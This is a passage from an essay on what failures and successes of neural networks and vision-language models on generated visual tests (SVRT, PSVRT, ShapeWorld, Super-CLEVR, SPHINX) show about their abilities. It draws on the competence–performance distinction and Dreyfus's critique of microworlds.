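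*Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) points out that the human and machine results are on different scales. The human figure is the share of people who gave seven correct answers in a row, and the machine figure is accuracy on new pictures. Someone guessing every time would get seven in a row within 35 pictures about 11% of the time. A program that sorted 80% of the pictures correctly would do so about 89% of the time, so it would usually count as having learned the rule by the human criterion. The difference in criteria doesn't explain why people needed six pictures and the program thousands, but it makes the program's error rates look worse than they are.

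### Small networks that failed

By 2018, the usual tool for images was the convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image in several layers. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine such networks on each SVRT problem. Even the best network for each problem did worse when the problem was about sameness than when it was about spatial relations. No network got significantly above chance on Problem 20, in which one shape is the mirror image of the other, after a million training pictures, whereas people needed about six to learn it.

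Ricci and colleagues saw a weakness in this comparison because the problems differ in their pictures as well as their rules, with some showing two curves and others three. They therefore built a generator, PSVRT, whose pictures can be used for both kinds of question. Each picture contains small squares filled with random black and white pixels. One task is to say whether the squares are arranged horizontally or vertically, and the other is to say whether at least two of them are identical. The tester can vary the number and size of the squares and the size of the image.

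A network was trained on 20 million pictures for each setting, and each training run was repeated ten times. It learned the horizontal/vertical task immediately in every run, with accuracy close to 100%. On the same/different task, it did well on small images, but more than half of the runs never got above chance when images were more than 60 pixels wide. Adding squares also lowered accuracy, while making them larger had no effect. Widening or deepening the network didn't change the overall pattern.

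A 4 × 4 pixel square can have 65,536 patterns and a 7 × 7 pixel square about 563 trillion, so a network that memorised patterns should have done much worse with larger squares. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network instead learns filters that subtract one region of the image from another, and that it needs a different filter for each position of one square relative to the other. Two 4 × 4 squares have about 12,700 relative positions in an image 60 pixels wide and about 125,000 in one 180 pixels wide, which would explain why image size mattered.

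*Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018), the fuller account of the work, reports that networks with equally sharp vision had no such difficulty when each item arrived in a separate input channel. The networks could therefore compare two patterns once someone had separated them. This undermines premise 1, since the task also requires working out which pixels belong to which object.

Kim and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion. Their networks were feedforward, passing information through the layers in one direction only, while the brain also sends signals back. They argued that feedforward networks have a "fundamental inability to efficiently and robustly learn visual relations", and that feedback processes such as attention are probably needed.

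### Competence and performance

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) used this case to show when a failure is good evidence that a system lacks an ability. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Linguists distinguish the two because fluent speakers sometimes misspeak or lose track of a long sentence, although they know the grammar. The distinction matters most with creatures that can't explain themselves. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, so they know more about gravity than their handling of toys suggests.

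The distinction between competence and performance can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts are unsuited to English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but no grammar. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than a failure to speak English would have been.

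Firestone recommends treating machines in the same way, by giving them human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or choosing a different version of the task for each. In one example, a network labels a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". The network can only choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes its answer less absurd than it looks. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance.

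Firestone then applied these checks to the same/different task and found that they didn't explain the networks' failure. Giving the networks human limitations couldn't help them, since people did better. Networks and people had the same two answers to choose from. The pictures didn't seem to favour humans, since ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar tasks. Firestone compared the networks to Nim, but allowed that another test might yet reveal the ability.

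### The same problems after pretraining

How the network was trained turned out to matter most, and none of Firestone's checks changes that. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer feedforward network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After further training on 28,000 pictures, compared with the million used in 2018, it reached high accuracy on all 23 SVRT problems, so these tasks do not require feedback connections.

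Changing the form of the input also helped. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes a method that solved many of the SVRT problems about sameness with only 20 training images. The method first applied a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns and turns repetition into easily detected peaks. This step in effect did the hard part of the task before any learning began.

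Firestone knew of an early version of Funke and colleagues' result and regarded it as inefficient brute force. Researchers still disagree about how much training is fair. Funke and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare adults, who have a lifetime of visual experience, with a network that starts from random weights. But Ricci and colleagues cite an experiment in which newborn ducklings learned the concept of sameness from a single example. Visual experience can't account for that, although evolution may have given ducklings something that a network has to get from pretraining. So the comparison still supports the claim that these networks need far more examples than animals do, but not that they can't learn the relation.

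### Pictures of a different kind

The next objection was that the networks had learned the training pictures rather than the relation. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), Puebla and Bowers found in 2022 that convolutional networks, including larger ones such as ResNets, did well on pictures like those in training but much worse on other kinds, although the rule was the same. Many readers took this to mean that such networks can't learn sameness in a general form.

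In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a network that can relate any part of an image to any other from its first layer. Each network started from random weights, from ImageNet training, or from CLIP training on 400 million captioned images. They then trained each on 6,400 images of a single kind, either squiggles like those in SVRT, handwritten characters, shapes with colour and texture, or photographs of objects. The test images always showed objects that were not in the training images.

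Networks that started from random numbers did no better than chance on squiggles, which confirmed the earlier failures. Those pretrained with CLIP scored close to 100% on new objects of the kind they had trained on. The table gives the accuracy of the CLIP-pretrained vision transformer on all four kinds:

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
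| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

If Tartaglini and colleagues had trained this network only on photographs and tested it on squiggles, it would have scored exactly 50%, and they could easily have concluded that it had no concept of sameness. But when the same design with the same pretraining was trained on squiggles, it scored between 80% and 90% on realistic 3D scenes of objects on a table and over 95% on everything else. In the 3D scenes, two copies of an object differ in rotation and lighting, so they never match pixel for pixel.

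Colour explains much of the difference. In photographs, a network can usually determine whether two objects are the same from their colour and texture, so it rarely needs to compare their outlines. Squiggles have only an outline. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this explanation with pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape. A CLIP-pretrained transformer that was then trained on coloured shapes classified 89% of these pairs as "same", compared with 2% for one trained on plain grey versions of the shapes.

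Another part of the failure came from how the network chooses an answer, which it does by computing a score for "same" and comparing it with a cutoff. On unfamiliar pictures, all the scores may shift to one side of the cutoff, so the network gives one answer every time even if it still scores identical pairs higher than different ones. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute some, but not all, of the low test scores to a miscalibrated cutoff. In Firestone's terms, failures caused by the cutoff are failures of performance.

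The evidence now supports a much narrower claim than the one made in 2018. Small convolutional networks trained from scratch learn sameness poorly, and many pretrained networks learn a version tied to colour or texture. The design still matters, since the CLIP-pretrained ResNet generalised less well than the transformer and was unreliable on the 3D scenes. But "cannot learn" is too strong even for convolutional networks. The 2025 paper reports that they can learn the relation through meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks to prepare it to learn new ones.

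### Models that someone else has trained

Testers usually can't retrain a finished vision-language model, so premise 3 concerns instructions. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Unlike a network trained on a single task, a vision-language model can do many things with an image, so a low score may mean that the prompt didn't get it to attempt the right one.

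*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that couldn't answer in the format a test required, although the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers showed the ability the test was meant to measure. Comparisons with people can also be uneven, because people often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets a single question. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers distinguish performance from competence when a language model scores well but rarely do so when it scores badly.

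*Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports the best-known failure of vision-language models on generated drawings. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues gave four commercial models seven tasks that any sighted person should find trivial, such as judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, and naming the circled letter in a word. The models averaged about 58% accuracy.

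The models did almost perfectly when there was more space between the shapes, so they could see the shapes but had trouble with small distances between them. If the title were right and they couldn't see, premise 2 would be false. The models also kept failing when the researchers changed the resolution and line thickness. This is evidence against low resolution as the cause, although these models divide an image into patches and may lose a gap of a few pixels.

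It is harder to rule out that the models had seen too few such drawings in training. People have little reason to publish pictures of two almost touching circles, so the training data probably contains few of them. Using Tartaglini and colleagues' method, one could train an open model further on one kind of drawing and then test it on others. If it improved on all of them, the original failure would have come from too little training on such drawings.

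Conclusions about vision-language models as a class also go out of date quickly. A 2025 paper's title claims that they can't even count to 20. That was a fair description of the models tested, but by 2026 Gemini 3.7 Flash counted up to 60 dots without a mistake.

### When a failure is strong evidence

A failure is more convincing if the model passes a control that differs from the task only in the ability being tested. PSVRT comes close, because its sameness and arrangement tasks use the same pictures. But a network can judge whether two squares are arranged horizontally just by locating them, so passing this control doesn't show that it can detect their patterns. When the items are in separate channels, the network still has to compare the same patterns and succeeds, which shows that it can detect them. Together, the two controls indicate that the network fails at separating the objects,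 which is a more useful result than a low score on sameness.

Testing several configurations helps only if they differ in ways that matter. Ricci and colleagues' nine networks had different depths and filter sizes, but none had more than six layers and none was pretrained. All nine failed on Problem 20, and the later success came from a kind of network outside that range. Repeated runs also matter, because a network such as MAC may succeed in only a few of them. After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (0.74¹⁰ is about 5%), and after thirty, about 10%.

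Human scores show whether the items are fair, but researchers often assume these scores instead of measuring them. In 2017, Kuhnle and Copestake expected people with enough time to be nearly perfect on ShapeWorld's statements, but didn't test this. Such expectations can be wrong. When Funke and colleagues asked people to pick which of two images contained a closed line among open distractors, 88% of the answers were correct. In SVRT, 14% of human attempts failed, so a program that fails the hardest problems may be failing where many people do.

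A human average is only a measure of performance. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on a set of abstract visual puzzles, notes that its averages describe typical internet workers at a given rate of pay, and that higher stakes or tighter time limits might have changed them. For showing that the items are solvable, whether anyone can solve them is more informative than the average.

A conclusion drawn from a failure is best supported by an account of the mechanism that predicts the failure. A vision transformer trained from scratch to judge whether two coloured shapes were the same scored about 92% on new coloured shapes. Tartaglini and colleagues then tested it on pairs that matched in only one respect. It called 86% of the pairs "same" when only the colour matched and 15% when only the shape did, about as often as when nothing matched. The network was evidently comparing colours, which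 predicts that it will fail on shapes without colour, and it scored 62.6% on plain grey ones. Together, these results are good evidence that this network can't judge sameness of shape, whereas the score of 62.6% alone could have had many causes.

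## What a success on generated scenes shows

Suppose a programmer sets out to pass ShapeWorld's tests without any machine learning. The program receives the pixels and the sentence, just as a model does, and works in four steps:

1. Find the objects. Every patch that isn't black is one.
2. Name each object's colour from the proportions of red, green and blue in its pixels. There are only seven colours to choose from.
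3. Name each object's shape by trying all eight shapes at every size and angle and keeping the best fit.
4. Turn the sentence into a logical formula with the grammar that ShapeWorld itself uses, and check the formula against the recovered list.

This program should score about 100% on every kind of statement if no objects overlap. It would fail at the first step on a photograph of a fruit bowl, because the background isn't black.

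What could someone conclude from the score alone? There are three claims to keep apart:

- **The system solves these items.** It gives the right answers to new items from the same configuration.
- **It has the ability within the domain.** It can count, or judge "left of", in any scene of coloured shapes.
- **It has the ability in general.** It can do the same in any picture.

A high score on enough new items establishes the first claim. The second claim is also true of the program, more so than of the networks Kuhnle trained. The program handles red squares correctly and would count fifty separate shapes as easily as five.

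The third claim is harder to judge. The program could count the apples in the bowl if it were given a correct list of them, so in one sense it can count anything. But it has no way to get that list from a photograph. A tester would be right to say that the program can count, but that could mislead a customer who wants it to count apples in photographs.

Nobody can read off the steps of a trained network as we can with this program. Even if the items contain no cues that give the answer away, a network with a perfect score may have learned something much like this program.

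### Dreyfus's objection

Around 1970, researchers at MIT hoped to make their microworlds gradually more realistic and combine them until the result approached an understanding of the real world. Dreyfus (1981) attacked this hope in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation*, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus briefly restated the argument in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguish a universe from a world. A universe is a set of related facts, and scientists can study one part of it in isolation and add the rest later. A world, such as the business world or the world of theatre, consists of objects, purposes, skills and practices that make sense only against a background of shared concerns. Nobody can build the everyday world from these smaller worlds, because each already presupposes it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call microworlds "isolated meaningless domains", which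 aren't even small worlds in this sense.

The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point about SHRDLU in 1985. The blog post *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026) quotes a conversation he imagined, in which a user offers to trade SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block. The word "trade" isn't in SHRDLU's vocabulary, and each explanation contains another word that is missing from it, such as "free", "act" and "people". A sensible reply would require knowing, for instance, that a second squirt gun is worth less to its owner than the first. Haugeland saw no natural limit to the facts that might matter to a trade, and concluded that the blocks world had removed the problem of understanding instead of simplifying it. He still credited Winograd's group with the important discovery that the world doesn't divide into independent fragments.

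The usual reply is that using a diagnostic test implies no claim about how understanding is built. An optician's letter chart is a meaningless domain too. There is more to seeing than reading the chart, but a patient who can't read it has a problem worth investigating. Kuhnle offers abstract data as a complement to real-world datasets, not a replacement. Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, note that CLEVR's makers suggest using it only as a diagnostic tool.

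I think this reply works for failures and for modest claims about success, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Kuhnle's unit tests are supposed to isolate abilities that form part of the eventual task, which assumes that the microworld and the task require the same ability. This is plausible for counting, once the objects have been identified, but less plausible for "big". In Pezzelle and Fernández's scenes, whether a square is big depends only on the other shapes in the picture. But people can call a dog big when it is the only thing in a photograph, because they compare it with other dogs they have known.

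Vision-language models also reverse the order that Dreyfus criticised, because they learn from everyday text and pictures before anyone tests them on coloured shapes. The blog post describes asking Claude to pretend that it had access to a blocks world and then making it Haugeland's offer. Claude answered that it had no way to accept a squirt gun but could add a red block anyway. When the user proposed a way to settle ownership, Claude agreed to the deal and joked about using the gun to threaten uncooperative pyramids. This single conversation tests language, not vision, but it suggests that a good score from such a model could reflect an ability it learned outside the microworld. Kuhnle's models learned all their English and vision from ShapeWorld, so this explanation can't apply to them.

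Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, extended the criticism to neural networks. A network has to treat new cases of the same type alike, but somebody must decide what counts as the same type. Dreyfus told a possibly apocryphal story about a network that the US army trained to detect tanks in photographs of a forest. It did well on unseen photographs from the same set but failed on photographs from another day. The original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

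In a microworld, the generator's rules determine which generalisation is right, and Dreyfus accepts this for "toy problems". A perfect score on ShapeWorld therefore means that the network's use of "left" matches the generator's on generated scenes. It doesn't show what the network would do where the generator has no rule.

### Bars and gratings, or natural scenes

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about how to study the brain. The December 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience* contained an article for each side, both about the early stages of vision. Researchers had mostly studied these stages by showing animals simple patterns, such as bars and striped gratings, and recording how single neurons responded.

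Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, report growing doubt that experiments with simple patterns are enough to explain how animals handle real visual tasks, and argue that natural stimuli are vital. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argue that natural images are poor stimuli for probing neurons. Many features occur together in a photograph, so when a neuron fires, the experimenter can't easily tell which one it responded to. Likewise, if tanks are photographed only in sunshine, a model that seems to recognize tanks may be responding to the sunshine.

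Rust and Movshon also argue from the history of their field. Around 1985, the standard model treated a neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, as little more than one or two filters applied to the image. By 2005, researchers had added several mechanisms, such as adjustment to overall contrast and suppression by whatever surrounds the neuron's own patch of the image. They had found all of them with artificial patterns rather than natural images.

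Yet Rust and Movshon don't think success on artificial patterns is enough. They want scientists to build a model of a neuron from its responses to artificial patterns and then test whether the model predicts the neuron's responses to natural scenes. If the prediction fails, the natural scenes won't show what the model is missing, so the scientists have to go back to artificial patterns to find out.

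This division of labour would also suit the testing of AI models, with one difference. Evolution and experience have adapted a neuron to natural scenes before anybody shows it a bar, so its response to the bar reveals something about how ordinary vision works. A network trained only on ShapeWorld has not been adapted to natural scenes, so its responses can't reveal this. A pretrained vision-language model is more like the neuron, at least until its developers train it on scenes like those in the test.

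A good score on natural images can also mislead. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes how artificial patterns exposed a fault in the usual design of a vision model, which failed to reproduce basic trends in masking, where one pattern makes another harder to see. The corrected model still did well on a large database of natural images, which suggests that such a database can't be relied on to reveal faults of this kind.

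### From generated scenes to photographs

Most studies of transfer test whether a *method* that does well on generated scenes also does well when trained on photographs, because researchers don't expect a network trained on cubes and spheres to understand photographs without further training.

One such method, NS-VQA, resembles the handwritten program but uses trained networks to recover the list of objects and translate the question. In *Super-CLEVR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested it on scenes that replace CLEVR's simple solids with 21 models of cars, buses, bicycles, motorbikes and aeroplanes. They also report accuracies for GQA, a dataset of 113,000 photographs with generated questions in the style of CLEVR.

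| Method | How it works | Super-CLEVR | GQA (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic NS-VQA | as NS-VQA, but allows for uncertainty about the objects | 95.8% | 39.7% |
| NS-VQA | runs a program on a recovered list of objects | 92.8% | 39.6% |
| NSCL | runs a program on learned representations of objects | 89.1% | 56.1% |
| MDETR | large network pretrained on 1.3 million image-text pairs | 82.4% | 61.7% |

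The order on photographs is nearly the reverse of the order on generated scenes. Allowing for uncertainty, Li and colleagues' own improvement added three points on the generated scenes and a tenth of a point on the photographs.

Part of the reversal probably comes from the training data. A generator can supply the exact outline of every object and the correct program for every question, and NS-VQA learns from both. Labels for photographs are never that complete, so a method that depends less on them has an advantage.

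*Calibrating Concepts and Operations (2021)* reports an even larger gap for the original NSCL, which scored 98.9% on CLEVR and 47.0% on GQA. (The 56.1% in the table comes from the same paper's model for photographs, without the calibration named in the title.) The paper attributes the gap to two differences. CLEVR's colours are equally common, whereas Li and colleagues report that white is more than 50 times as common as gold in GQA. Questions about photographs also contain many redundant details, so some reasoning steps matter much more than others.

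Results from another method show that a large improvement on CLEVR can barely carry over to another dataset. *Interpretable Visual Reasoning via Induced Symbolic Space (2020)* compares four settings for the number of reasoning steps in its model. Changing this number raised accuracy on CLEVR from 94.3% to 99.4%, which removed about nine in ten errors, but raised accuracy on GQA only from 55.1% to 55.2%.

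A single method can do well on both generated scenes and photographs. *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models (2019)* notes that researchers weren't testing the best methods for CLEVR on photographs, or the best methods for photographs on CLEVR. It tested five leading systems on eight datasets and found that many didn't transfer well, but its new model rivalled the best on all eight.

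A finding about why a method fails may also carry over when its score doesn't. Li and colleagues varied how much unnecessary detail the questions contained. In "What colour is the large bus behind the cyan car?", for example, "large" and "behind the cyan car" are redundant if the scene contains only one bus. After training on questions full of redundant detail, MDETR scored 90.4% on similar questions but 66.3% on questions without any. NS-VQA scored about 93% on both.

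They then removed the redundant steps from GQA's questions about photographs. MDETR lost 14.6 points, NS-VQA 7.0 and NSCL 2.6. MDETR was the most vulnerable, as the results on generated scenes had predicted. But those results had also suggested that NS-VQA would be almost immune, whereas it lost 18% of its correct answers on the photographs, not far from MDETR's 24%.

The counting results that Jia and colleagues published in 2026 allow a rough check of whether a finished vision-language model's score on generated images predicts its score on photographs. Across their nine models, the correlation between accuracy on generated images of dots and accuracy on photographs is 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But this comes almost entirely from the two Gemini models, which led on both. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.17. For example, Qwen3-VL 32B and GPT-5 mini tied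 on the dots, but Qwen3-VL 32B got about twice as many of the photographs right. The 0.17 is very uncertain because it comes from seven models tested on only 50 dot images each, but in these results the dot scores identified the two leaders and were a poor guide to how the other models ranked on photographs.

### New items, old rules

ShapeWorld's scenes practically never repeat, so a model can't pass by memorising answers. But the same program generates every scene, with the same colours, range of sizes and definition of "left". A network can learn these rules as well as, or instead of, the ability being tested. BERT's sharp drop in performance on logic puzzles from a different generator, described above, is an example.

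Li and colleagues measured the effect by changing how often things appear. In one version of their data, each colour is half as common as the one before it, so the most common of the eight colours covers 128 objects in 255 and the rarest covers one. Shapes and materials follow the same rule. After training on this version, the methods faced new scenes with the same frequencies and new scenes with the order of the frequencies reversed:

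| Method | Same frequencies | Reversed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic NS-VQA | 95.3% | 79.7% |
| NS-VQA | 92.5% | 71.3% |
| NSCL | 91.1% | 55.1% |
| MDETR | 90.7% | 57.0% |

All the scenes in both columns were new. The first column alone shows four methods within five points of each other, all apparently close to mastering the task.

Some of the loss may be due to a lack of training examples. If the halving applied to all 21 vehicle models, the four rarest would have appeared about once in total in the 20,000 training images, too rarely for any method to learn to recognise them.

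A model's score can also depend on how the objects look. Li and colleagues trained NS-VQA on vehicles in a single colour, and it scored 95.2% on new scenes with single-colour vehicles. On the same layouts with the same questions, it scored 82.0% when some parts of each vehicle had different colours or materials, and 73.1% when the surfaces also had patterns such as dots or stripes. After training on the patterned vehicles, it scored 92.7% on those and 94.1% on the plain ones. Whether NS-VQA "has the ability within the domain" therefore depends on whether the domain includes patterned vehicles. More realistic generators, such as the one behind InfiniBench, widen the domain, but a program still determines what the rooms contain.

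Public code makes it easier to train a model on a generator's output. Medeiros released the generator for the TACIT puzzles along with the puzzles and the seed, the number from which the program derives all its random choices, so anyone can recreate the 6,000 puzzles exactly. If a developer had trained a model on those 6,000, a tester could detect it by testing the model on puzzles made with a new seed. But if the developer had trained on puzzles from many other seeds, a new seed would produce the same kinds of puzzles the model had practised. The tester would then have to change the rules, for example by adding a kind of pattern that the released code can't produce.

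### Practising on generated puzzles

Developers have a good reason to train on such items. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so every attempt must be marked. A generator produces the answers along with the items, which makes the marking automatic and free.

Alam, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *SPHINX*, built a generator for both testing and training. It has 25 types of task, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, finding the shortest path across a tiled board, or matching a pie chart to a bar chart. People should be able to answer by looking, without pencil and paper. The test contains 100 questions of each type. The table shows some of the scores in per cent:

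| Kind of task | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL 235B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 87.4 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 30.0 |
| Counting | 70.4 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Symmetry and patterns | 69.9 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 43.6 | 26.0 |
| Sequences and transformations | 82.9 | 51.5 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 19.0 |
| Paths and connected regions | 65.8 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 13.8 |
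| All | 75.8 | 51.1 | 44.6 | 41.3 | 23.6 |

GPT-5 had the highest average. Two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 39.9% and 23.6%. Gemini 3 Flash scored below Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a much smaller open model, which got 24.7%. That is odd enough that I would want to rule out a problem with the settings or the answer extraction. All these models date from 2025, so the scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

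Alam and colleagues then trained four small open models on 20 of the task types and withheld the other five. A model wrote five answers to each question, the program marked them, and the training made the better answers more likely. Afterwards, the researchers also tested the models on eight outside benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy before and after training:

| Model | 20 practised types | 5 withheld types | 8 outside benchmarks |
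|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 20.6% → 32.0% | 18.6% → 22.6% | 51.3% → 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.5% → 42.6% | 21.6% → 26.8% | 56.4% → 57.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 30.6% → 44.0% | 24.8% → 33.6% | 64.1% → 66.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.3% → 44.6% | 26.4% → 30.4% | 66.4% → 68.8% |

The gains shrink as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. They are 11 to 17 points on the practised types, 4 to 9 on the withheld types, and 0.6 to 2.8 elsewhere.

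Even the first column should be read with some care. Alam and colleagues generated 100,000 items and kept 1,600 of each practised type, which they say they chose to be as *similar* as possible to the test items. Choosing the least similar items would make more sense, so this may be a wording error. If it isn't, some of the gain comes from practising on near-copies of the test items.

Much of the gain on the withheld types comes from one of them, which asks how many small shapes lie inside, outside, above or below a larger one. Alam and colleagues point out that it resembles a task the models had practised, counting the objects inside a sheet. Without it, the average gain on the withheld types falls to between 1.5 and 2.5 points for three of the four models. With 100 questions of each type, gains that small could easily be chance. The fourth model, Qwen3-VL 4B, still improved clearly, by 9.5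 points.

On the outside benchmarks, the two Qwen3 models gained 4 to 8 points on LogicVista, MathVision and MathVerse, which consist largely of logic puzzles and maths problems with diagrams. They gained 0 to 2 points on BLINK and MMVP, which test perception mostly with photographs. Practice on generated puzzles seems to have helped with other puzzles and diagrams, but hardly at all with photographs. This was a short training run on small models, and Alam and colleagues couldn't afford to try larger ones.

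None of the four models reached 45% even on the task types they had practised, so access to a generator doesn't guarantee that a model will master its rules. A low score after practice is stronger evidence of a missing ability than a low score without practice, because unfamiliar items can't explain it.

A high score becomes weaker evidence. Suppose that a tester considers it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have some general ability, and that a model with the ability would get a high score 95% of the time. If a model without it would get a high score only 5% of the time, a high score makes the ability

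0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95% likely.

Now suppose that the developer has trained the model on the generator's output, and that this lets a model without the general ability get a high score 70% of the time. The same score then makes the ability only

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58% likely.

I made these numbers up, and the real ones would depend on the task and the amount of practice. Companies rarely disclose which generators they have trained on, so an outside tester of a commercial model usually doesn't know which of the two calculations to use.
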